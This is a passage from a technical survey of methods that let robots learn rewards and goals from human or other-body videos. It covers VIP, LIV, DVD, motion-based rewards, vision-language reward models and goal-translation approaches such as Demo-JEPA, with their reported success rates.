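The first term pulls the start of the clip towards its end. The second term grows when a frame is less than $1 + \gamma d(o')$ from the goal, so it pushes each frame about one unit further from the goal than the next frame. If every frame were exactly this far from the goal and $\gamma$ were 0.9, the frames one, two and three steps before the goal would be at distances 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and no frame would be further away than 10.

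Unlike time-contrastive training, VIP pulls together the two frames furthest apart in time and lets the middle ones spread out between them. In a small comparison on videos of one task, VIP's distance to the goal fell smoothly, while the time-contrastive distance had many local minima.

Smoothness matters because VIP's reward is the amount by which the distance falls in one step, $d(o_t) - d(o_{t+1})$. Whenever the distance curve bumps upward, the robot is penalised even if it is making progress. Alakuijala and colleagues also tried rewarding the change in distance and found that it worked worse than their own formula, possibly because it was noisier.

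In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, each filmed from three viewpoints, a planner using VIP's reward solved about 30% of the easier cases, and 44% when it had more candidate movements to choose from. Planners using the other encoders often did worse with more candidates, which suggests that they were exploiting flaws in the reward. Ma and colleagues scored the candidates in the simulator itself, so errors in a world model did not affect the results.

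The experiments on a real Franka arm used about 20 robot demonstrations per task. The reward determined which moments of those demonstrations the policy should copy most closely. R3M is an earlier encoder trained on the same human video, with captions. Each figure comes from ten trials.

| Task | VIP encoder, plain copying | VIP encoder and reward | R3M encoder and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 80% |
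| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Place a toy melon | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% |

The measure of progress here came from human videos, but all the movements the policy learned and the scenes in the goal images came from robot data.

### LIV: a typed goal in the same space

VIP can't use text instructions such as *Put the cup on the shelf*. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds a text encoder whose output lies in the same space as the image embeddings. It keeps VIP's loss for images and adds a contrastive loss that pulls the last frame of a clip towards the clip's caption and pushes the last frames of other clips away from that caption.

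VIP's loss reduces to the contrastive loss plus a constant when the goal is a caption and the clip is its last frame shown twice, because $d(o)$ and $d(o')$ are then equal. LIV starts from the weights of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and was trained with the same kind of contrastive loss. It then trains on EPIC-Kitchens, about 90,000 captioned segments of first-person kitchen video.

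LIV's curves fell as the robot approached the goal in robot videos too, although LIV had never trained on robot data. In one video of a robot putting a hat on a bottle, the curve had a bump where the robot lifted the hat higher than necessary. The curves were less smooth for typed goals than for goal images.

A reward with a smooth curve on a successful video was not always useful for planning. With typed goals and no robot data, planning with LIV's reward succeeded in 1.3% of trials in the simulated kitchen and 29.7% on a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Fine-tuning on robot data from the same environments raised these rates to 20.0% and 55.2%. On a real Franka arm, the team used LIV's embeddings as input for imitation learning but did not test its reward.

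### DVD: are these two videos the same task?

The oldest of these methods is the only one that uses a person's performance of the task as the goal. In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) trained a classifier, DVD, to judge whether two videos show the same task. Training uses three videos at a time, two with the same task label and one with a different label, and raises the score of the matching pair while lowering the score of a mismatched pair. The videos come from Something-Something and from robot demonstrations. Each is equally likely to show a person or a robot, so the classifier often has to match a hand with a gripper.

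A person specifies the robot's task with one video of someone doing it. A planner then proposes movements, a video prediction model generates a clip of what each movement would look like, and DVD scores each clip against the human video.

In simulation, Chen and colleagues tested DVD on three tasks absent from its human and robot training videos. When DVD was trained only on robot videos of other tasks, 33% of trials succeeded. Adding human videos of nine tasks raised the success rate to 55%, though adding videos of twelve tasks raised it to only 46%. On a real WidowX arm in an unfamiliar toy kitchen, the results out of 20 trials were as follows.

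| Reward | Close a door | Push a box to the left (task not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 5 | 5 |
| DVD, robot videos only | 5 | 6 |
| DVD, with human videos of 6 tasks | 13 | 14 |
| DVD, with human videos of 12 tasks | 10 | 9 |

Human video clearly helped, but with 20 trials the best number of tasks is uncertain.

DVD can work across a change of camera and body partly because its goals are coarse. Its training labels are phrases like "closing something", so two clips of people putting cups at opposite ends of a shelf would count as a match. The reward would therefore do little to guide a robot to the end shown in the owner's video. Chen and colleagues say they tested DVD only on coarse tasks.

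### Painting out the hand, or leaving a dot

Another approach is to edit the difference between bodies out of the pictures before training the reward. The simplest edit removes the hand and fills in the scene behind it. Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023), in *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*, argue that this also removes useful information, and they divide each frame into a picture of the surroundings and a picture of the agent.

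1. A segmentation program outlines the hand, or the gripper in a robot's video.
2. An image-generating model fills in the outlined area. It also receives three earlier frames, so it can copy a part of the scene that the hand had not yet covered.
3. The software puts a green dot at the highest point of the outline. A hand and a gripper therefore look the same to the reward network.

Chang and colleagues trained networks to estimate from a single frame how far a task had progressed. The tasks were opening drawers, cupboards and fridges, with 261 to 419 EPIC-Kitchens training clips for each. They tested the networks on 25 videos of a hand-held grabber tool doing the same tasks. The table shows the average rank correlation between the estimated progress and the true order of the frames.

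| Input | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Original frames | 0.558 |
| Hand or gripper painted out | 0.605 |
| Painted out, with a dot in its place | 0.614 |

Most of the gain comes from painting out the hand, and the dot adds little. But the dot may matter more when a robot learns from the reward. In a test where a Stretch robot had to learn how far to extend its arm to grasp a drawer handle, the version with the dot worked best.

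If the person's hand and the robot's gripper are painted out, the picture looks the same whether the gripper is far from the cup or about to grasp it. The reward stays flat until the cup moves, so it can't guide the gripper toward the cup. Painting out the hand does stop a planner from copying a person's posture. But the background generated in its place is a guess unless an earlier frame shows what was behind the hand, and a single goal photo has no earlier frames.

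The dot restores information about the approach but not about the grip. It can be in the same place whether the gripper has closed on the handle or just missed it. Placing the dot at the highest point also suits first-person video, where hands usually enter from below with the fingertips on top. In a side view of a gripper pointing down, the dot might mark the wrist instead of the fingertips.

Filling in each image took 13.6 seconds. This hardly matters for a goal photo, which is filled in only once, but a learner that scored 15,000 images this way would need about 57 hours just to fill them in.

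### Rewarding the movement of objects

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, by Verghese and Atkeson, avoids the hand by scoring only the objects. Its case against rewards based on the time left until the goal has three parts:

- People pause and get distracted. If someone stops for three seconds while carrying a cup, every frame before the pause counts as three seconds further from the goal, although the cup is no further from the shelf.
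- Collections of human video contain few failures, so the reward can't learn to distinguish a finished task from an attempt with similar movements.
- The network learns its estimates from pictures of people and then has to apply them to pictures of a robot.

To train their alternative, they collect first-person clips with a matching label for each task, follow points on the relevant objects through each clip, and teach a network to predict where the points will be in the next frame. When the robot makes an attempt, the software compares the predicted displacement $\Delta \hat p$ of each point with the observed one, $\Delta p$:

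$$r_t = \sum_{p} \max\left(\frac{\Delta \hat p \cdot \Delta p}{\lVert \Delta \hat p \rVert\, \lVert \Delta p \rVert},\; 0\right)$$

A point that moves in the predicted direction gets a reward of 1, and one that moves sideways or backwards gets 0. A pause in a human clip now distorts the reward only at that moment.

The formula doesn't penalize moving an object backwards, so a robot could in principle collect the same reward repeatedly by pushing a cup forwards and pulling it back. This wouldn't work with VIP's reward, because the distance lost on the way back cancels the gain.

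A real Franka arm learned from its 10 demonstrations, then made 100 practice attempts over 60 to 90 minutes, using either the motion reward or VIP's. Each number below averages three such runs, with 20 test trials per run.

| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP's reward | After practice with the motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
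| Wipe a counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

The robot did worse on all three tasks after practicing with VIP's reward than it had before. In one cloth-folding run, the gripper skipped the first corner, moved straight to its position in the goal image and stopped there. In one attempt at the microwave, the gripper missed the handle and pulled back anyway. This attempt earned some reward under VIP but none under the motion reward, because the microwave hadn't moved.

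These results seem to contradict VIP's 90% success rate at folding a towel. This is probably because the earlier test used the reward only to choose among movements from successful demonstrations, so the robot could not discover that moving its gripper to the right place was enough to earn a high reward. A robot or planner that searches for high reward will find such errors.

The motion reward had one advantage in this comparison, because it learned from clips of the task it was scoring, whereas VIP is a single model for all tasks. The two rewards did equally well on a simulated cabinet, where the robot had 300,000 steps to learn instead of about 15,000.

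### Human or robot, stage by stage

All these papers describe learning from human video, but their setups differ. In most of them, people appear only in the data used to train the reward.

| Method | Training the reward | Specifying the goal | Doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD | Human clips | Image from the robot's own camera | Simulated arms |
| VIP | Human first-person video | Image of the robot's scene | Simulated and real Franka; the real arm also had robot demonstrations |
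| LIV | Captioned human first-person video, plus robot data for the best results | Text or image | Simulated arms; real Franka for imitation only |
| DVD | Human clips and robot demonstrations, with task labels | Video of a person | Simulated Sawyer, real WidowX |
| Painted-out hand with a dot | Human first-person clips of one task | None, because each reward covers one task | Real Stretch |
| Motion reward | Human first-person clips of one task | None, because each reward covers one task | Simulated and real Franka, after robot demonstrations |

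Only DVD could use the owner's video from another kitchen as its goal. A photo of the owner's hand would be an untested input for HOLD, VIP and LIV, even though their encoders were trained on many images of hands. Every comparison in training was between images of hands, but this one would be between a hand and a gripper.

### Rewards from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers questions about them. To produce a reward, it typically takes the instruction and the robot's video and estimates how much of the task is done. GVL, an early example, shows the model the frames in shuffled order so that it can't simply give later frames higher scores.

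Reward research has largely moved to vision-language models. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classifies 114 reward models, including VIP and LIV, but tests neither of them among its 27. *Robometer* compares its reward model with GVL and several newer models, and the five baselines in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) all use vision-language models. There seems to be no direct comparison of VIP with current models, so it is hard to say how far behind it is.

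*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) still bases its reward on time. It trains a network to predict the signed time between two frames, as a fraction of the video's length, and rewards the robot for the predicted time between its last two images. Training on frames in reverse order as well teaches the network that going backwards is negative progress. With 100 robot videos per task, this method beat every other method tested, including VIP, on nine of ten simulated tasks. The paper criticises VIP's loss as unbounded and hard to optimise, and GVL's answers as too inconsistent to use as a reward.

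Like HOLD and VIP, their method estimates progress from single images, so it can't distinguish between moments that look the same. Suppose a hand looks the same reaching for a drawer four steps before the end as it does withdrawing one step before the end. The network will estimate 2.5 steps for both, which is the average. Liu and colleagues suggest giving it several recent frames instead.

Specialised training gave vision-language models only a small lead at first. *RoboReward* (2026) fine-tuned one to grade finished attempts from 1 to 5, with an average error of 0.67, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a real robot that had been putting a toy giraffe beside a bowl put it inside after its policy was fine-tuned under the guidance of such a reward.

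Liang and colleagues tested models on 1,117 videos of real robots, including many failures. The best models are good at judging finished attempts. When several attempts at a task differed in how much they achieved, GPT-6.1 Sol and two other models gave the most complete one the highest final score at least three quarters of the time. A random choice would have been right less than half the time.

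They are much worse at judging each moment, which is what a robot needs while it is learning. Given a whole sequence of images, GPT-6.1 Sol detected 24% of the moments when progress was lost, and 74% of the setbacks it flagged were real. Given two images at a time, it detected 36%, but only a third of the setbacks it flagged were real. Models tended to detect a dropped object but not one placed in the wrong spot, which looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction. Some also made the same error as VIP with the microwave handle. Three of the specialised models scored at least half of the failed attempts in two sets of misleading cases as high as a typical success. These cases included wiping with an empty gripper and putting an object in the wrong place.

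A typed instruction avoids the mismatch between a person's hand and a gripper, but the reward still depends on the camera. A model's output switched between progress and setback more often when the main camera was swapped than when the same video was run twice. For five models that accept several camera views, a poor main view plus two others gave better judgments than a good view alone.

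## Translating another body's goal into one the robot can reach

Software can translate the goal image into one that shows the outcome as the robot's own arm would produce it, seen from the robot's camera, and then plan with an ordinary goal distance. A learned reward instead keeps the original image and changes how the software scores progress towards it. If the translation is accurate, the robot can reach the new goal and the distance can fall to zero, but otherwise the planner will work towards the wrong outcome.

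### Redrawing demonstrations as pictures

The early systems translated pictures. Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Imitation from Observation*, trained a network on pairs of videos that show the same task in different surroundings. The network takes a frame of one video and the opening frame of the other, which shows the second scene's layout and camera angle, and predicts what the second video shows at the same moment. With $o^i_t$ for frame $t$ of video $i$ and $M$ for the network, training reduces

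$$\lVert M(o^i_t,\, o^j_0) - o^j_t \rVert_2^2$$

so the two videos have to run in step. A further loss keeps the network's internal summary of a translated frame close to its summary of the real one. The robot's reward is the negative distance between these summaries, which already comes close to planning towards a translated embedding.

After training on 60 videos of people ladling almonds, a real Sawyer arm got 66% of its almonds into the pan. But the bodies differed little in this test, because the person and the robot used the same tool and the team cropped the videos to the task area to hide the difference between their arms. The team left larger differences in body to future work.

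Smith, Dhawan and colleagues (2019), in *AVID*, translated pictures of a person into pictures of a robot arm, without any matching pairs. They used CycleGAN, an existing method that trains two networks together. $G$ turns human pictures into robot pictures and $F$ does the reverse, while two more networks learn to tell translated pictures from real ones. $G$ and $F$ have to fool these judges and also undo each other's work, so training reduces

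$$\lVert x - F(G(x)) \rVert_1 + \lVert y - G(F(y)) \rVert_1$$

for human pictures $x$ and robot pictures $y$.

This is a cycle-consistency loss, and like XIRL's it can be low even when the match is wrong. If $G$ swapped the left and right ends of a shelf and $F$ swapped them back, the round trip would recover the original image, and the judges couldn't detect the swap if cups were equally common at both ends. These networks tend to leave things where they are, so such a swap is unlikely, but the loss doesn't rule it out.

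The robot's pictures were taken while it moved at random and someone occasionally put a cup in its gripper or opened a drawer. The robot never had to perform the task, but its pictures had to cover the important situations. The user then picked the frames of the human video that ended each stage, such as those showing the cup in the coffee machine. For each stage, Smith and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the translated frames from other robot pictures, and a planner searched for movements that raised the classifier's confidence.

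With about 20 minutes of human recording and three hours of robot practice, the arm completed the coffee task in 8 of 10 trials and fetched a cup from a drawer in 7 of 10. Copying demonstrations that a person gave by steering the robot succeeded in 9 coffee trials and 4 cup trials. Imitating the whole translated video, instead of its key frames, never completed either task. Translation errors may have contributed, but the same imitation method also failed in every trial when it learned from real robot videos.

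### Demo-JEPA: predicting the goal embedding

*Demo-JEPA* predicts the goal embedding directly instead of generating a goal image, since a planner that compares embeddings doesn't need the image. It uses V-JEPA 2.1 as the encoder for both bodies. It also works in short steps, so each translated goal describes the robot a little later in the task rather than at the end.

The translation takes three pictures. One is the robot's current camera image, with embedding $z^t_k$ (the $t$ stands for target). The other two come from the demonstrator's video, one at the present stage and one $n$ steps later, with embeddings $z^s_k$ and $z^s_{k+n}$ ($s$ for source). Two attention modules combine them:

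$$f_{\text{emb}} = \text{Attn}(Q = z^t_k,\; K = z^s_k,\; V = z^s_k)$$

$$f_{\text{mot}} = \text{Attn}(Q = z^s_{k+n},\; K = z^s_k,\; V = z^s_k)$$

An attention module compares each cell of the picture in $Q$ with every cell of the picture in $K$ and returns, for each cell of $Q$, an average of the contents of $V$ weighted toward the best matches. The first module relates the two bodies. It can match the robot's gripper with the demonstrator's, and the cup in one picture with the cup in the other. The second module relates two moments of the demonstration. It can match the cup on the shelf in the later frame with the cup on the table in the earlier one, and so record where the cup went. After training, the two modules may not separate these roles so clearly.

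A small convolutional network merges both results with the robot's current embedding, and a transformer turns the mixture into the translated goal $\hat z_{\text{goal}}$. Training reduces

$$\lVert \hat z_{\text{goal}} - z^t_{k+n} \rVert_2^2$$

The training target is the embedding of the robot's own camera image $n$ steps later, so training needs recordings in which both bodies reach the same stage at the same time. The team also shifted the earlier demonstrator frame at random by a few steps and kept the later one fixed, because a robot performing the task is rarely at exactly the same stage as the demonstration.

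The planner then runs its usual search, with $\hat z_{\text{goal}}$ in place of a goal image's embedding. Once a new camera image comes within the threshold of this goal, the software advances both demonstrator frames by one step and translates again.

Before use, a last round of training freezes the translation and adjusts the world model so that its prediction for a recorded sequence of actions matches the translated goal instead of the embedding that actually followed. This should make planning tolerate consistent errors. If every translated goal is off by the same vector $e$, the world model learns to be off by $e$ too, and the right action still scores best. The threshold test doesn't benefit, because it compares the translated goal with the embedding of a real picture, and the two remain $\lVert e \rVert$ apart even when the robot has done everything right.

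Besides a goal image, such as a photo of a cup on a shelf, this method needs a frame showing the demonstrator at the same stage of the task as the robot.

### Direct, translated and own-body goals

*Demo-JEPA* is unusual in comparing three kinds of goal for one robot. Direct goals are the unchanged embeddings of the demonstrator's frames. Own-body goals come from recordings of the robot doing the task, which nobody would have in normal use. Translated goals have to outperform direct goals and can at best be expected to match own-body goals.

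In simulation, a Franka arm imitated demonstrations by a Sawyer arm. In the laboratory, a real Franka imitated a UR5e arm. The team trained both the translation and the robot's actions on familiar tasks, and only the translation on a second group. They trained neither on a third group of unseen tasks, so the robot had only the demonstration to guide it. The table shows success rates in simulation (30 trials per task) and on the real robot (20 trials per task).

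| Method | Familiar tasks | No action training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct goals | failed / failed | failed / failed | failed / failed |
| Translated goals | 31% / 43% | 45% / 55% | 36% / 25% |
| Own-body goals | 34% / 55% | 55% / 58% | 42% / 28% |
| Video Prediction Policy | 47% / 65% | 28% / 53% | 4% / 0% |
| XSkill | 39% / 45% | 17% / 40% | 3% / 5% |
| Policy given translated goals | 28% / 65% | 44% / 73% | 18% / 15% |

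The direct goals failed on every task, even though both bodies were robot arms. This is the clearest evidence so far that V-JEPA embeddings don't transfer between bodies by themselves. On the real robots, however, the difference in bodies may not be the only cause. The two arms were in separate workspaces with only roughly similar camera placements, so errors from the change in viewpoint would also have affected the direct goals.

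Translating the goals recovered most of the performance lost by using another body's goals. Success rates were between 3 and 12 percentage points lower than with own-body goals, and on the real robot's unseen tasks the gap was a single trial (10 successes out of 40 with translated goals, 11 with own-body goals). The planner caused larger losses, failing in at least 42% of trials in every group even with own-body goals. The groups contain different tasks, so the low success rates on familiar tasks don't mean that training on a task did harm.

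On familiar tasks, Video Prediction Policy, which chooses actions using a video-generating model's internal predictions, did best of the three imitation methods. It had learned those movements from the robot's own recordings, so it didn't have to search for them. XSkill, which matches videos of different bodies to a common set of skills, also beat translated goals on these tasks. Both methods almost always failed on unseen tasks. But on the real robot's tasks without action training, Video Prediction Policy nearly matched translated goals, with 21 successes out of 40 compared with 22.

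In the last row of the table, a policy receives the translated goal as an extra input, without a planner. On the real robot, it did better than the planner in the first two groups, even when the planner had own-body goals, but the planner did better on unseen tasks. A good translation is therefore useful beyond planning, and a policy may make better use of it for tasks close to the training data.

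The variety of tasks in the paired videos mattered more than the number of videos. Success on unseen tasks was 27% when the team kept all the simulated tasks but only a fifth of the videos for each, and 18% when it kept a fifth of the tasks and all their videos.

None of the demonstrators was a person, and the two real arms even carried the same model of gripper, so the part touching the object looked the same in both pictures. Frames would also be harder to pair with a human demonstrator. In simulation, the team made matched videos by moving the second arm's gripper along the path of the first. For the real arms, they recorded demonstrations separately and used a video-alignment method to match frames by progress. Only the second procedure would work for a human hand. *HOST* and similar methods show that such alignment is possible, but nobody seems to have tried this translation with it.

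### Goal images with human hands in view

In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) give a robot goal images of human hands and leave any translation to the network. Their policy, HumanWAM-Goal, takes a goal image, a typed instruction, the current camera images and the robot's state. It generates a short stretch of future video and the next 1.6 seconds of movement. The policy doesn't compute a distance to the goal, so a hand in the goal image can't leave some distance remaining once the task is done.

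The training data combined 14,618 hours of robot recordings with up to 45,938 hours of first-person human video. Both used the same format for movements, mainly the position and orientation of each wrist and the opening of each gripper. For a person, the distance between thumb and index fingertip stands in for the gripper's opening. A fifth of the training examples had no goal image, and the rest took theirs from later in the same recording, usually a few seconds ahead or at the end of a step. A robot that has to act on a picture of a human hand therefore faces a combination absent from training, because every goal image came from the same body as the movements paired with it.

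The experiments measured how much human video helps a robot on tasks for which it has no demonstrations, which is a different question. A real two-armed robot, tested on 20 tasks with ten trials each, succeeded 20.0% of the time on average after training on robot data alone, 26.0% with 15,901 hours of human video added, and 30.5% with all of the human video. On the ten harder tasks, success rose from 8% to 19%, and to 27% when every training batch was half robot data. The balance between the two sources evidently matters, although over all 20 tasks the half-and-half batches did no better, at 29.0%.

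Ma and colleagues show four runs with goal images that include hands, but give no success rate. In one pair of images, a person's hands appear with a brown notebook in the rightmost or leftmost slot of a rack. In the other pair, a covered mug is near a monitor or beside a file rack. The robot used the same network weights in all four runs and produced the pictured arrangement each time, which is good evidence that the image determined the outcome. But the robot had first trained on demonstrations of its own for these tasks, so it may only have needed the image to select among outcomes it had practised. The goal images also came from a first-person camera much like the one on the robot's head, which is an easier case than images from a phone in a doorway.

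The same work includes a modern version of picture translation, in which an image generator, GPT Image 2.5, drew the finished task for a simulated benchmark from the robot's starting image and the instruction. A language model checked that each training picture showed the right object, destination and arm, with the background and viewpoint unchanged, and the team regenerated the pictures that failed. With generated goals and 50 demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded in 92.7% of trials in the standard scenes and 84.6% in altered ones. Because the robot had practised every task, we can't tell from these figures how much the drawn goals contributed. The checks covered the pictures' appearance, not whether the arm could physically produce the result.

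### Shared actions for different hands

Different bodies can also share a description of movements while each keeps its own goals. *DexLatentWorld* (Mohan, Huang and Potamias, 2026) does this for hands, using points in 3D space instead of pictures. One network takes two scenes 0.2 seconds apart and infers a latent action of 32 numbers. A second network predicts how every point in the scene moves under that action.

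The training data consisted of 76 recordings of people handling objects, plus computed versions of the same movements for eight robot hands, so each movement existed in nine bodies. A contrastive loss treated two bodies' latent actions for the same movement as a match.

To test how much information about the body remained in the network's numbers, a simple classifier was trained to identify which of eleven robot hands was in use. It was right 26.6% of the time using the latent action, which is the network's code for a movement, and 85.3% of the time using the encoder's description of the scene. Guessing would give 9.1%. The latent action had lost most of its information about the body, but the description of the state had not. Because a goal is a state, this result doesn't make it easier to compare a picture of a person's hand with one of a gripper.

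The real-robot test used only goals recorded with the robot's own body. Its hand, a Sharpa Wave with 22 finger joints, was not among the training bodies, and the planner succeeded in 86% of 50 trials of pushing, grasping and lifting. To set each goal, the team put the robot into the final pose and recorded its joints and the scene. The planner then minimised the distance between the predicted points of the hand and those of the recorded pose. This distance did not include the objects, so an empty hand in the right pose would have scored perfectly. The objects therefore had to be in the same positions as during the recording.

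A person's hand could supply the goal if software first computed the equivalent robot pose, as Mohan and colleagues did for their training data. This would translate the goal using geometry instead of a learned translator, but they didn't test it.

### Goals that leave the body out

The owner may not care about any hand, human or robot. If the goal specifies only the object, there is no other body to translate. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* follows this approach with its module for turning a target pose into a goal embedding, which the paper trains on the robot's own recordings. Given the present embedding $z_t$ and the coordinates $c_{t+k}$ of the relevant objects $k$ steps later, the module $m$ learns to reduce

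$$\lVert m(c_{t+k},\, z_t) - z_{t+k} \rVert_2^2$$

At run time, the target coordinates replace $c_{t+k}$. Someone has to label the coordinates in the training recordings, but no goal image is needed.

If several arm positions fit the target, a module trained with squared error tends to predict the average of their embeddings, which may not correspond to any real state. The team also tried a module that samples one plausible embedding instead. When the modules weren't given the present embedding, sampling raised success on the cube task from 72.0% to 78.8% for one world model but lowered it from 65.2% to 61.6% for another. When they were given it, the two kinds of module had success rates within three percentage points of each other on that task.

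A goal described in words also doesn't specify a body. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) plans with an existing network trained to match videos with descriptions. Its world model predicts the embedding of the video that would follow each candidate movement. The matching network, which is kept frozen, compares this prediction with the instruction, and the robot carries out the movement that fits best. Training the world model requires robot videos with recorded actions but no captions.

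The world model receives each movement as pictures of the arm in its future positions, which software draws against black from the position of the robot's camera. The model then predicts how everything else will respond. A new arm therefore needs only a new drawing. On simulated pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects and wording, the planner solved 87% with the Panda arm it had trained on and 83% with an xArm6, which it had not trained on. When the world model received the actions as plain numbers, the planner solved only 24%.

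These tests mostly measure whether the planner picks the right movement from a short list. Each simulated scene had 12 candidate movements taken from demonstrations, so guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. On a real Franka arm, the system completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place tasks, but a grasp generator and a motion planner had proposed the movements. When the planner had to search for its own pushes, in 51% of trials it moved the named cube at least 3 cm without disturbing anything else.

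### What each method needs from the two bodies

The methods differ most in the recordings or models they require before another body's goal becomes usable.

| Method | From the robot's body | From the demonstrator's body |
|---|---|---|
| Picture translation with pairs, Liu and colleagues | An opening frame of its scene, with the tool from the videos | Time-aligned videos in several settings |
| Picture translation without pairs, Smith and colleagues | Pictures of random movement in the important situations | Demonstrations and some random movement |
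| *Demo-JEPA* | Recordings with actions, and videos aligned with the demonstrator's | Videos aligned with the robot's |
| HumanWAM-Goal, Ma and colleagues | For the runs with hand goals, its own demonstrations of the tasks | First-person video with hand movements |
| Shared hand actions, Mohan and colleagues | A model of its shape and joints, and a recorded goal pose | 3D recordings of human hands |
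| Target pose | Recordings with labelled object positions | Nothing |
| Language, Li and colleagues | A model of its shape and joints, and the camera's position | Nothing |

Adapting to a new gripper would take the least work for the two methods that use a model of the robot's shape, because the manufacturer usually supplies that model. *Demo-JEPA* would probably require new paired videos.

### When the translation is wrong

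If a translation puts the cup 10 cm too far to the left, the robot can still reach that state, so the goal distance falls to zero there and the software counts the goal as met. With an untranslated picture of a hand, some distance would have remained, showing a mismatch.

A translation can also describe a state that no robot could produce. Demo-JEPA's squared error tends to average possible outcomes, as the target-pose module does. If two equally likely outcomes have embeddings a distance $D$ apart, their average lies $D/2$ from each. The planner can still head for either outcome, but reaching it won't satisfy a threshold below $D/2$. In the published procedure, the robot then keeps planning towards the old goal, and the software doesn't translate again even if the cup has slipped. The short steps and the robot's current image should make such ambiguity rarer.

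Some of Smith and colleagues' translated pictures had visible errors, such as a gripper in the wrong place or a deformed cup. To compensate, whenever the classifier labeled a stage as complete, the robot waited for a person to confirm or reject this with a key press. After a rejection, the robot moved randomly nearby, and the new pictures were added to the classifier's training data as examples of failure. Each correction made the classifier rely less on translated pictures and more on real pictures of the robot. The coffee task took 131 key presses and the drawer task took 126.

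*Demo-JEPA* has no such check, and its goals are harder to inspect because a predicted embedding is only a long list of numbers. A translated picture lets the owner notice a deformed cup before the arm moves. With a target pose, they can see that the cup is meant to stand 10 cm from the end of the shelf and correct the number if it is wrong.
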